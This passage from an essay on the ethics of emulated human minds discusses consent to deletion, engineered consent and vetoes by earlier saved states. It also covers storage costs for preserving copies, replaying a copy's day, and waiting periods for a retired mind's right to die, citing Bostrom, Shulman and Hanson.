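An employer can avoid most of this problem by asking the copy again, when the job is done, whether she agrees to be deleted. If she has changed her mind, the employer slows or pauses her instead. Asking takes about a minute of her time, but the deposit has to be large enough to cover her upkeep if she says no.

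Her answer also has to be her own. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent doesn't reliably protect a mind if somebody has engineered it to consent, or if one unusually compliant person copies herself into a huge exploited class. They suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind approve or veto later changes to it. If an employer had edited the copy to be content with deletion, someone could wake the version of Alice saved this morning and let her object. Pressure from the clan would be harder to detect, since a copy may say yes only because a million siblings expect her to.

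If most one-day copies said no, employers would have to pause them or run them very slowly. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the final state of each of today's most advanced AI systems, and think that spending about 0.1 percent of the system's running budget on this might be reasonable. For a copy of Alice that works one subjective day, the same share would pay for about 27,000 years of storage at Hanson's middle estimate of storage costs, or 43 minutes at the unfavourable prices.

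As a cheaper fallback, they could also keep just enough information to work out the final state later. For a one-day copy, that means Alice's state that morning, which all the copies made that day can share, and an exact record of everything this copy saw, heard and received during the day. Anyone who wanted the copy back could use the record to rerun the day from the morning state. This would cost about a cent in processing, but the copy would have to live through the day twice, which might be unpleasant if it was a bad day.

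Retired minds may also want to die. If they have a right to suicide, there are good reasons to add a waiting period measured in the mind's own time. A month's wait at human speed costs about 30 cents and gives Alice a month to reconsider. At a millionth of human speed, a month on an outside clock would give her less than three seconds. Nobody who gains from her death, such as a landlord or an heir, should confirm her decision. If she still wants to die, the right has to cover her stored copies as well, or somebody could restart her.
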